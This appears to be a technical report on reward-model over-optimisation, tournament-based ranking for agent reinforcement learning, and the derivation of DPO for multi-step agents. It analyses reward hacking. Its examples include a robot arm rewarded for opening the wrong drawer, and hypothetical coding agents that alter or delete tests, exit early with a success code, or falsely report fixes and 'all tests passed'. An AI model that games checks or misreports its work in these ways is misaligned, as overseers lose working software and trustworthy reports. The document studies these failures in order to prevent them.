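Even with the same agent, too much training on a reward model can make behaviour worse while the score keeps rising. This is *over-optimisation*. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models by having a program generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their formula for the true reward as

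$$R_{\text{true}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K$$

where K grows with the logarithm of n and measures how far the selected answers have moved from the reference policy. With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0.5, quality rises until K reaches 4, then falls, and is back where it started at K = 16. In one later case, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model kept apologising until training collapsed. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this kind of decline, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

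In these cases quality eventually falls, so a trainer who measures it can stop in time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice because the agent also gets better at its task. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer in a stack. Its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from eight frames of it. At the start, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the drawer above it in another 14.1%.

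Over five training runs with Robometer as the reward, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be due to chance. A second learned model, RoboReward-8B, gave similar results to Robometer. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

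The usual test of a reward model would not have revealed the problem. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the original policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. But most of those failures are easy to recognise because the arm barely moves a drawer. When the failure is one where the arm opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

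A simplified calculation shows why both outcomes become more common. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given reward multiplies the reference policy's probability of each outcome by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose Robometer scores both right and wrong drawers at 0.8 and other failures at 0.2, and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
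| Right drawer | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 40% |

Training replaces ordinary failures with whatever scores better, and a wrong drawer scores as well as the right one. Raising β doesn't solve this. With β = 2, the right drawer rises only to 21% and the wrong one rises to 17%, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

This calculation needs only attempts by the original policy, so trainers can do it before training. Luo and colleagues tried it on a second task, stacking a particular cube while a decoy cube lay nearby. They predicted that in one of three arrangements, Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy. Training raised the rate of decoy stacking from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated it in the other two.

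To fix this, they had the program redraw the frames before scoring an attempt, with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have opened nothing. With this change, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. The fix works only if a program can redraw the scene and the instruction names everything the robot should move.

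The result suggests that comparisons of random pairs may not train a reward model to distinguish the right drawer from a wrong one. At the original success rates, only about 5% of random pairs would compare a right drawer with a wrong one. A reward model could fit the other 95% almost perfectly without learning the difference.

### Ranking attempts against one another

A trainer can avoid fitting a reward model by asking a judge about new attempts throughout training. Many language-model agents already learn from several attempts at a time through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from 2024. The agent attempts the same task N times, each attempt i gets a reward R_i, and its advantage is

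$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the attempts start from the same state, so μ estimates how well the policy does on average from there. Older algorithms usually train a second network to make that estimate. GRPO then makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far each probability can move in one update.

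If one of four attempts to repair the date library passes the hidden tests, it earns 1 and the others earn 0. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Tasks such as planning a holiday have no hidden tests, so trainers often ask a language model to score each answer. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this stops working as the agent improves. In the paper's example, nearly all attempts scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and rescoring an attempt changed its score by about as much as scores differed between attempts.

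GRPO makes this worse, because dividing by a small σ turns tiny differences into large advantages. Suppose four plans should score 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, but errors of up to 0.03 produce scores of 0.84, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.86. The best plan then has an advantage of −1.34, and training makes it less likely.

### How ArenaRL works

ArenaRL replaces the scores with a knockout tournament among the attempts. For each task:

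1. The agent makes one "greedy" attempt, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and N − 1 attempts with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each random attempt with the greedy one. It reads both runs in full, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer, and scores each run. It then does this again with the order swapped, and the program adds the two sets of scores.
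3. The program uses these scores to seed the tournament. The greedy attempt's score is its average over all its comparisons.
4. The highest seed meets the lowest, the second highest meets the second lowest, and so on. The loser of each match is out.
5. Attempts that survive longer rank higher. Those that go out in the same round are ordered by their average scores in earlier matches.

Seeding prevents the two best attempts from meeting in the first round, where one would be eliminated and rank no higher than much weaker attempts. The greedy run is a convenient common opponent because it usually reflects the agent's typical performance.

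Suppose the agent writes four travel plans, and seeding gives plan P a score of 8, plan Q a 7, the greedy plan G a 6 and plan R a 4. In the first round, P beats R and Q beats G. In the final, the judge compares P and Q directly for the first time and prefers Q. The final order is Q, P, G, R, where G ranks ahead of R because its seeding score is higher.

The program converts each rank, counting from 0 for the winner, into a reward and then an advantage:

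$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

| Plan | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1.34 |
| P | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| G | 2 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| R | 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The policy update is then the same as in GRPO, including a KL penalty weighted by β.

These are the same four advantages that the noisy scores produced, in a different order. Ranks exaggerate small differences as much as dividing by σ does, so ArenaRL can help only if the judge gets the order right more often when it sees two runs together. This is plausible because a judge that sees both plans can notice that only one leaves time to catch the train.

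### What the tournaments gained

Zhang and colleagues first compared ways of running the tournament, with eight attempts per task. The agent was an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on example runs. To test it on travel planning, they had model judges compare its runs with reference runs from stronger models. Before reinforcement learning, it won 16.4% of these comparisons, excluding ties.

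| Method of ranking eight attempts | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt against the greedy one only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | About 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. The saving grows with the number of attempts. Both methods take six comparisons for four attempts, but for 16 attempts seeded elimination takes 30 instead of 120. Training with larger groups produced better agents. The win rate was 20.8% with groups of two and 41.8% with groups of 16, the size used for the main travel-planning result. GRPO with each attempt scored separately ended at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning.

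On a second benchmark, in which agents search the web and write reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures count only the tasks in which the agent produced a valid answer. Much of ArenaRL's advantage was that its agent did so far more often, on 99 of the 100 test tasks compared with 17 for GRPO, so GRPO's win rate is based on 17 reports.

The comparison with GRPO is flawed because ArenaRL's judge read whole runs, while the GRPO judge read only final answers. A later experiment in the ArenaFlow paper helps separate the effect of comparing attempts from the effect of reading whole runs. It included Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs of attempts but shows the judge only the final answers. Pref-GRPO's win rate on travel planning was 32.2%, nearly double the 16.4% for GRPO with scores, so comparing answers helped even when the judge couldn't see the whole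 runs.

Another limit is that the tests resemble the training. Model judges also made the test comparisons, and one of the two, Qwen3-Max, was the judge during training, so an agent could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Human evaluators agreed with the model judges 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that such learning explains the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues also report that on travel requests from the Chinese map service Amap, the company's main measure of success rose from 69% to 80%, but they don't define the measure.

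### Repeated tournaments and credit for single steps

One unlucky match can knock out a good attempt. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of luck by running several tournaments on the same attempts and reshuffling them before each round. An attempt earns a point for each match it wins. The program then rescales the points so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst 0, and adds another point if the answer follows the required format. In some versions, the judge sees four attempts at once and picks two to go through.

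They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight attempts per task. After two passes through the training data, their best version scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, while comparing all pairs gave 50.57. But they trained each of their ten versions only once, and the scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 with no clear pattern. The average was 51.8, only about one point above comparing all pairs. The size of the improvement is therefore very uncertain.

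Separate scores don't always fail. In the same experiment, GDPO, which has the judge score each criterion separately, reached 50.71, slightly above all pairs. After the first pass it was well behind, with 40.61 against 46.25. Separate scoring was also much faster. Training through the first pass took about 11 hours on average, compared with 68 for three tournaments per task and 89 for all pairs. The comparison methods might look less impressive if every method trained for the same number of hours.

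To check whether the agents had only learned to score well with the judge used in training, Yang and colleagues had a different model score the reports written after the first pass. All four tournament versions they tested still scored higher (38.6 to 43.1) than all pairs (35.5) and GDPO (33.5).

A tournament also rewards the winner's mistakes along with its good decisions, a problem that SP3O reduces by comparing segments. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep ArenaRL's tournament but have the judge also list the steps that won each match. For step k of attempt i, the advantage becomes

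$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

where g runs from 0 for an ordinary step to about 1 for the most important. In the winning plan of four, an ordinary step keeps its advantage of 1.34 while the most important step gets about 2.68. Steps that decided later rounds count for more, because they beat stronger opponents. Attempts with a negative advantage get no adjustment, so the method doesn't identify the steps that caused a failure.

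The judge also writes reusable strategies, such as checking whether a cable car needs a separate ticket. The program stores these as "skills", tracks which ones helped win matches, and adds the three most suitable to the agent's instructions for each new task.

ArenaFlow raised the win rate on travel planning from ArenaRL's 35.9% to 55.4%, and on research reports from 54.7% to 69.1%. (ArenaRL's figures are lower than in its own paper because here it started without example runs.) The two methods made a similar number of calls to the judge, 248 for ArenaFlow and 240 for ArenaRL. Without the extra credit for important steps, ArenaFlow's win rate on travel planning fell to 48.6%, and without the stored skills it fell to 41.2%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the written advice these skills give the agent, rather than from a better reward.

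The judge identified important steps fairly reliably. In a sample of 200 comparisons, 82% of the steps it listed matched the majority view of three human experts, and it found 77% of the steps that the experts had marked.

### When every attempt is bad

Ranking rewards the best attempt in a group even when every attempt is bad. Suppose the agent makes four attempts to repair the date library. One changes the test and admits it, another changes the test and reports a successful fix, a third makes the program exit early with a success code, and the fourth deletes the test suite. An attentive judge might rank them in that order. The first attempt then has an advantage of 1.34, the same as an excellent repair would get for ranking first among good attempts, and training makes changing the test more likely. With GRPO and hidden tests, all four would earn 0 and the policy would not change.

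This does less harm if some attempts are real repairs, because a real repair should beat the other attempts in its group and so lower their rewards. If 5% of attempts are real repairs, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance.

Rewarding the least bad attempt can be useful. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with ArenaRL without first showing it example runs. On one type of travel task, its win rate against reference runs rose from 0 to 71% after 160 training steps. Although the early attempts all lost, some were presumably closer to a working plan than others, and rewarding those helped the agent improve. Openly changing a test, by contrast, isn't a step toward repairing the library. If the judge sees only the final reports, the winner may be the attempt with the most convincing false report.

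Trainers can't detect the problem from the training reward either, so they need an outside test. The average rank in a group is the same whether the attempts are excellent or terrible, and Yang and colleagues warn that for this reason they can't tell from their reward curve whether training has converged.

Training can also include a minimum standard. Tournament-GRPO gives a point for correct formatting, but this is a weak standard because a badly formatted attempt that wins every comparison gets the same total reward as a well-formatted one that loses every comparison. If every attempt in the group is badly formatted, the winner still gets a positive advantage. A stricter rule would set the advantage to zero for any attempt that wins its group but fails a basic check, such as a check that it left the tests unchanged. The agent would then learn what to avoid from a bad group without learning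 to imitate its winner.

### The theoretical cost of comparisons

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that in many settings learning from comparisons doesn't take far more experience than learning from rewards, even though a comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model or another known formula of the same kind.

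In their method, the judge compares a new run with one fixed run many times. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the new run's share of wins into the difference in reward between the two runs, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use. It asks the judge only when the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree about the new run. The agent needs no more experience than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long the agent trains.

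The formula has to be known, because the same share of wins could mean a large gap with an erratic judge or a small gap with a careful one. Wang and colleagues proved that if the formula is unknown, even unlimited comparisons may not determine the best policy. They may also fail to determine it when the judge never makes mistakes, as in the earlier example of the gamble.

Large gaps in reward also take more comparisons to measure. A small change in reward shifts the judge's choices about 38 times as much when two runs have equal reward as when their rewards are 5 apart. The number of comparisons the proof requires grows with the square of that factor, so allowing for gaps of 5 multiplies the number by about 1,400. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical method could keep the gaps smaller by choosing a fixed run closer in quality to the new ones.

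Training often begins with old comparisons from judges of uneven skill. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) analysed a method that starts from such a dataset and then has the agent explore and collect new comparisons. They proved an upper limit on how far, on average, the agent's final policy falls short of the best one.

Mao, Fan and colleagues proved a more general result in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (ICML 2026) for agents that learn only from comparisons of whole trajectories. Their total regret over T training attempts grows no faster than √T, apart from slowly growing factors. Ignoring those factors, quadrupling the number of attempts doubles the upper bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per attempt. Regret also grows as √T when agents learn from rewards, so by this measure learning from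 comparisons isn't fundamentally slower.

The other factors in the bound can still be large. When the environment and rewards are linear functions of d known features, and each attempt has H steps, the bound is proportional to

$$d\,H\,\sqrt{T}\,\max\!\left(H^{3/2},\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)$$

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. If H^(3/2) is the larger of the two terms, doubling the length of the attempts multiplies the bound by 5.7. For a coding agent that takes 500 steps, H^(3/2) alone is about 11,000. The real cost may be far below the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that learning from comparisons of such long runs is affordable.

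## How DPO is derived, and what changes when an agent acts over many steps

Reward models and tournaments both produce numbers that reinforcement learning then maximises, so the agent must keep making new attempts throughout training. DPO can instead train on a fixed set of preference pairs. It relies on a formula for the best policy under any reward with a KL penalty. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward for which a given policy is best, so a trainer can fit the policy directly to the judge's choices.

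*Direct Preference Optimization* derives DPO for a single choice, such as one answer to a prompt. An agent makes many choices, and the environment responds after each one. Researchers have extended the derivation to agents in several ways but disagree about whether its central step still works.

### Deriving DPO for one choice

Let x be the prompt, y an answer, and r(x, y) the hidden score behind the judge's choices. Training looks for the policy that maximises

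$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

As in the example of the robot arm and the drawers, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the partition function. To check that no other policy does better, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as

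$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π\*.

In the date library, suppose again that the agent has two options once the test file is open. The reference policy opens the source file 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. If opening the source file is worth 1, editing the test is worth 0, and β = 0.5, then Z = 0.9e² + 0.1 ≈ 6.75, and the best policy opens the source file 98.5% of the time.

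Calculating Z is easy with two options. A language model can write an astronomical number of different answers, and nobody can add them all up. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, β log Z is 0.955. The first term is 0.045 for opening the source file and −0.955 for editing the test, so adding β log Z to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

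The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. The unknown Z has disappeared, and only probabilities that the two models can calculate remain. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\,\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

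where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. This is the same loss that trains a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the learned reward. Hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight, as they do when training a reward model. In the paper's experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model's output to degenerate.

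The lower β is, the further the policy moves for a given preference. If judges choose the winner 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the policy has to multiply the odds of the winner against the loser by e^(1/β). Odds that start at 9 to 1 rise to 24 to 1 with β = 1. With β = 0.1 they rise to about 200,000 to 1, so the policy is nearly certain to choose the winner over the loser, although judges did so only 73% of the time.

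DPO can fit any preferences that a separate reward model could. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the judge's choices nor the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be shifted in this way to take the form β log(π/π_ref).

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs six things to be true:

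1. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the hidden score is the reward that training ought to maximise.
2. Both behaviours start from the same state.
3. The agent controls everything that affects the reward.
4. The policy can give any probability to any behaviour.
5. The reference policy gives some probability to every behaviour in the pairs.
6. The comparisons cover the behaviours that the trained policy might choose.

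Several of these conditions are easy to satisfy with chatbots. A trainer can sample both answers from the reference policy for the same prompt, so the answers share a starting point and each has a nonzero probability under that policy. After the chatbot has written its answer, nothing else happens that could change the answer's quality.

DPO is harder to apply to agents because two clips of a robot usually start from different positions, and a slow website or an awkward customer can spoil a run in which the agent did everything right. The derivation also requires that the policy can take any form, which is a problem for single responses as well as for agents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula for the best policy comes from optimising over all possible policies. A neural network can represent only some of them, so DPO may settle on a different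 policy from the one in the formula.

### Many steps in a predictable environment

The agent writes only part of a run, so it can't choose a whole run the way it chooses a word. The loss above may therefore not be correct if we treat a run as one long answer. To find out when it is, we need to derive the loss one step at a time.

Two papers use essentially the same algebra but define an action differently. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats each message, including any code the agent wants to run, as an action, and treats the tool's output as the environment's response.

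Let V(s) be the highest total that the agent can expect from state s onwards, adding up rewards and subtracting KL penalties. (The earlier V\* didn't subtract penalties.) Let Q(s, a) be the total after the agent has chosen action a. If each action always leads to the same next state, then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

Choosing an action is now just like choosing an answer, except that Q takes the place of the reward:

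$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$$

Solving for the reward of a single step gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

Every state has its own partition function, which looks like trouble. But when we add up the rewards along a run, each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum "telescopes", and since a finished run has no reward left to collect, only the value of the starting state remains:

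$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0)$$

Suppose one run passes through states worth 2.0, 2.6 and 1.9 before it finishes, and another run from the same start passes through states worth 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The drop in value at each step, counting the end as 0, is −0.6, 0.7 and 1.9 in the first run, and 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the second. Both sets add up to 2.0, so the values cancel when we compare the runs, even though one run is longer. This cancellation is also why the partial-return and regret models agree about complete runs.

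The loss for many steps is therefore

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\,\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

Xiong and colleagues write η for β, and their formula swaps the winning and losing runs. Minimising it as written would train the agent to imitate the losing runs. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) gives the loss with the winning run first, as this report does.

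### What the log-ratios measure

At each step, β log(π\*/π_ref) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the optimal advantage with KL penalties included. The trained policy therefore contains an estimate of how good each action was, even though the judge compares only whole runs.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for such estimates in a model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the summary to say $250,000 and a management job. The model's log-ratios changed mainly at these false details, although its training labels had compared only complete summaries. The evidence is a few examples, and summaries are much shorter than an agent's run.

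DPO can also make the winning behaviour less likely, and the log-ratios help explain why. If we draw actions from the reference policy and average their log-ratios, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This average is negative whenever training has changed the policy. In the date library example, the log-ratio is 0.09 for opening the source file and −1.91 for editing the test. With weights of 90% and 10%, the average is −0.11.

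The reference policy is often a model trained to imitate the winning answers. Those answers are then typical of its output, so DPO has to lower their log-probabilities on average. It lowers those of the losing answers further, which is enough to reduce the loss. The probability taken from both goes to answers that no judge has compared, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that this could cause over-fitting.

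### Moving the reference policy

An agent's first preference pairs come from a policy that may be poor, so Xiong and colleagues collect new pairs from the current policy after each round of training. They must then decide whether to keep the original reference policy or replace it with the latest trained policy.

If the trainer keeps the original reference policy, more rounds improve the estimate but don't change the target, which stays at 98.5% in the date library example. If the trainer replaces the reference policy after every round, each round multiplies the odds by another e^(1/β). If every round reaches its target, the agent opens the source file 98.5% of the time after one round, 99.8% after two and 99.97% after three. Three rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.17.

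Replacing the reference policy therefore gradually removes the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because an agent that moves further from the starting policy can improve on the tasks it trains on but is more likely to get worse at others.

### Why trainers mask the output of tools

The record of a coding agent's run contains text from two sources. The agent writes messages and commands, while the computer returns file contents, test results and error reports. The probability of the whole record is the product of both kinds of step:

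$$P_\pi(\text{run}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where o_t is the tool's output. The reference policy's record has the same P(o | s, a), because a test suite prints the same results whichever model runs it. When we divide one probability by the other, these factors cancel, so the tool's output should add nothing to the loss.

A language model gives a probability to every token in the record, including tokens that came from a tool. Unless the trainer masks the tool's tokens, by setting their terms in the loss to zero, training will count them as the agent's own output. Xiong and colleagues note that some earlier methods did count outside messages as the agent's output.

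Suppose a losing run contains 200 words by the agent and a 3,000-word error report. Without masking, most of the terms in that run's loss come from the report, so the update makes the model worse at predicting such reports and teaches it very little about how to avoid the error. In a winning run, the update would train the model to predict the words "all tests passed", and the agent might then write them without running the tests.

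Masking the tool's output affects only the loss. The agent still reads that output as part of the state in which it chooses its next action.

### When the outcome depends on luck

Masking is correct in any environment, but the telescoping sum needs a predictable one. If an action can lead to several next states, Q contains the average of their values, while the run reaches only one of them:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

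The values then no longer cancel completely, and the total reward becomes

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The last term is the gap between the value the agent reached and the value it could have expected. It is zero for the mathematical agents that Xiong and colleagues trained, because the same code always prints the same result. An agent that talks to customers has a nonzero term because customers can reply differently to the same message.

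Randomness is harmless when it doesn't change the value of the state the agent reaches. For example, a test report may include the time of day, which changes the text on every run without affecting that value.

Otherwise the errors can build up over a long run. Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the luck term is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances. If each of 25 steps changes the value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the luck term has a standard deviation of 1 and the limit is 4. A luck term of 4 would turn an even comparison into a 98% preference.

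### A gamble that DPO gets wrong

The effect on the policy can be serious even with a single decision. Action a pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays 0. Action b always pays 7. On average, a pays 6, so b is better by 1. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the right policy picks a with probability

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{7}} \approx 27\%$$

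Now suppose that a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares how the attempts turned out:

| What happened after action a | Frequency | Payoffs, a against b | Chance that the judge prefers a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble paid off | 60% | 10 against 7 | 95.3% |
| The gamble failed | 40% | 0 against 7 | 0.1% |

On average, the judge prefers action a in 57% of comparisons. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, DPO's predicted probability that the judge prefers a equals π(a), so the policy that best fits the labels picks action a 57% of the time. It earns 6.43 on average, less than the 6.50 from tossing a coin and the 6.73 from the right policy. Training has made the agent worse, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help.

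The error arises because the logistic function flattens at large differences. A loss of 7 far outweighs a win of 3, but a judge is already almost certain at a difference of 3, so its preference can barely get stronger at 7. The labels therefore mostly record how often *a* wins rather than by how much, and training on them rewards luck.

Changing β doesn't solve the problem. With β = 0.1, the right policy almost never gambles, but DPO's policy gambles 95% of the time. A higher β only brings both rates closer to 50%.

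The error nearly disappears if the payoffs are small compared with the judge's noise. If they were 0.1, 0 and 0.07, the judge would prefer a in 49.75% of comparisons, and DPO would learn almost exactly the right policy. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so averaging the judge's choices gives nearly the same answer as averaging the payoffs. The bias is therefore largest when careful judges compare very different outcomes.

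A separate reward model can avoid the bias if its input includes the outcome. From enough comparisons, it can learn to score winning the gamble 3 above b and losing it 7 below b. Reinforcement learning then tries the gamble many times, and the average reward turns out lower than b's. DPO skips those attempts, so its training doesn't average over the gamble's outcomes.

### Correcting for luck with a value function

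To correct the loss, a trainer can estimate the luck in each run and add it as a margin:

$$-\log\,\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)} + C^w - C^l\right)$$

C is the luck term for each run. In the gamble, it is 10 − 6 = 4 when a succeeds, 0 − 6 = −6 when a fails, and 0 for b. If the policy's log-odds of choosing a are −1, the loss predicts a gap of −1 + 4 = 3 after a success and −1 − 6 = −7 after a failure, which match the judge's choices. Log-odds of −1 mean the policy chooses a 27% of the time, so the margin gives the right policy.

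The trainer needs a second network to estimate V, as well as several samples of what could happen after each action. For a web agent, that means repeating the same search or asking many simulated customers the same question. The value network also has to learn from some estimate of the rewards, which DPO was meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method then starts to look like ordinary reinforcement learning, and they leave this approach to future work.

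### DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take a different approach because they hold that the partition function can't cancel over many turns. Their method, DMPO, replaces the KL penalty on the policy's choices with a penalty on the situations the agent gets into. For a run of T actions, let

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{c_T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi), \qquad c_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t$$

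This is the share of an agent's time spent taking action a in state s, with earlier steps counting for more. Ordinary penalties compare what two policies would do in the same state. Shi and colleagues also want to discourage the agent from entering states that the reference policy rarely visits, where one mistake tends to lead to another.

They maximise the average reward minus β KL(d^π ‖ d^ref). The solution has the same form as before:

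$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

There is now one Z for all states, because d is a single distribution over every state and action. Solving for the reward gives β log(d\*/d^ref) + β log Z at each step. The discounted sum of rewards over a run of T steps therefore contains c_T copies of β log Z. With γ = 0.9, that is 4.1 copies for 5 steps and 6.5 for 10, so Z cancels only when the two runs being compared have equal length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each run's sum by c_T, which leaves one copy in each.

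The chance of reaching a state depends on every action that led to it. The ratio of d^π to d^ref at step t is therefore the product of the policy ratios at steps 0 to t, since the environment's own probabilities cancel. An early action counts again at every later step, which gives step t a total weight of

$$\varphi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

DMPO's loss is the multi-step DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by this weight. For γ = 0.9 and five steps, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Most of the decline comes from the repeated counting rather than the discount, because the weights still fall from 1 to 0.2 when γ is very close to 1. With γ = 0, only the first action has a nonzero weight.

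Low weights on late steps can help if losing runs tend to end in repetitive nonsense. But the last action may be important. In Run B, the agent ends by falsely reporting that it has fixed the bug, and that report gets a weight of only 0.16.

### Does the partition function cancel?

In the telescoping sum, Z(s) cancels when the environment is predictable and two complete runs share a start. Shi and colleagues argue that it can't cancel over many turns while the penalty applies to the policy, because it depends on the current state. Their argument uses the single-choice formula, in which the exponent contains only the immediate reward. Over many steps, the exponent has to contain Q, which includes the value of the next state, and that value cancels the next state's partition function. This also holds with discounting, provided the penalties are discounted as well as the rewards. Their claim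 is correct for random environments, where the luck term remains.

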